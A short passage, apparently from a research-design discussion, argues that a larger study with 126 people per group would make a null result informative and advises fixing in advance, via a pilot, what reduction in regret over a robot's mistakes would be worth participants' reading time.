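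The larger study would also make a null result more informative. With 126 people in each of the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate extends about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so an estimate of zero would rule out all but a small benefit. Whether a small benefit matters depends on how serious the robot's mistakes are. The researchers should therefore decide before they start how large a reduction in regret would justify the time people spend reading, and use a pilot to convert that amount into standard deviations.
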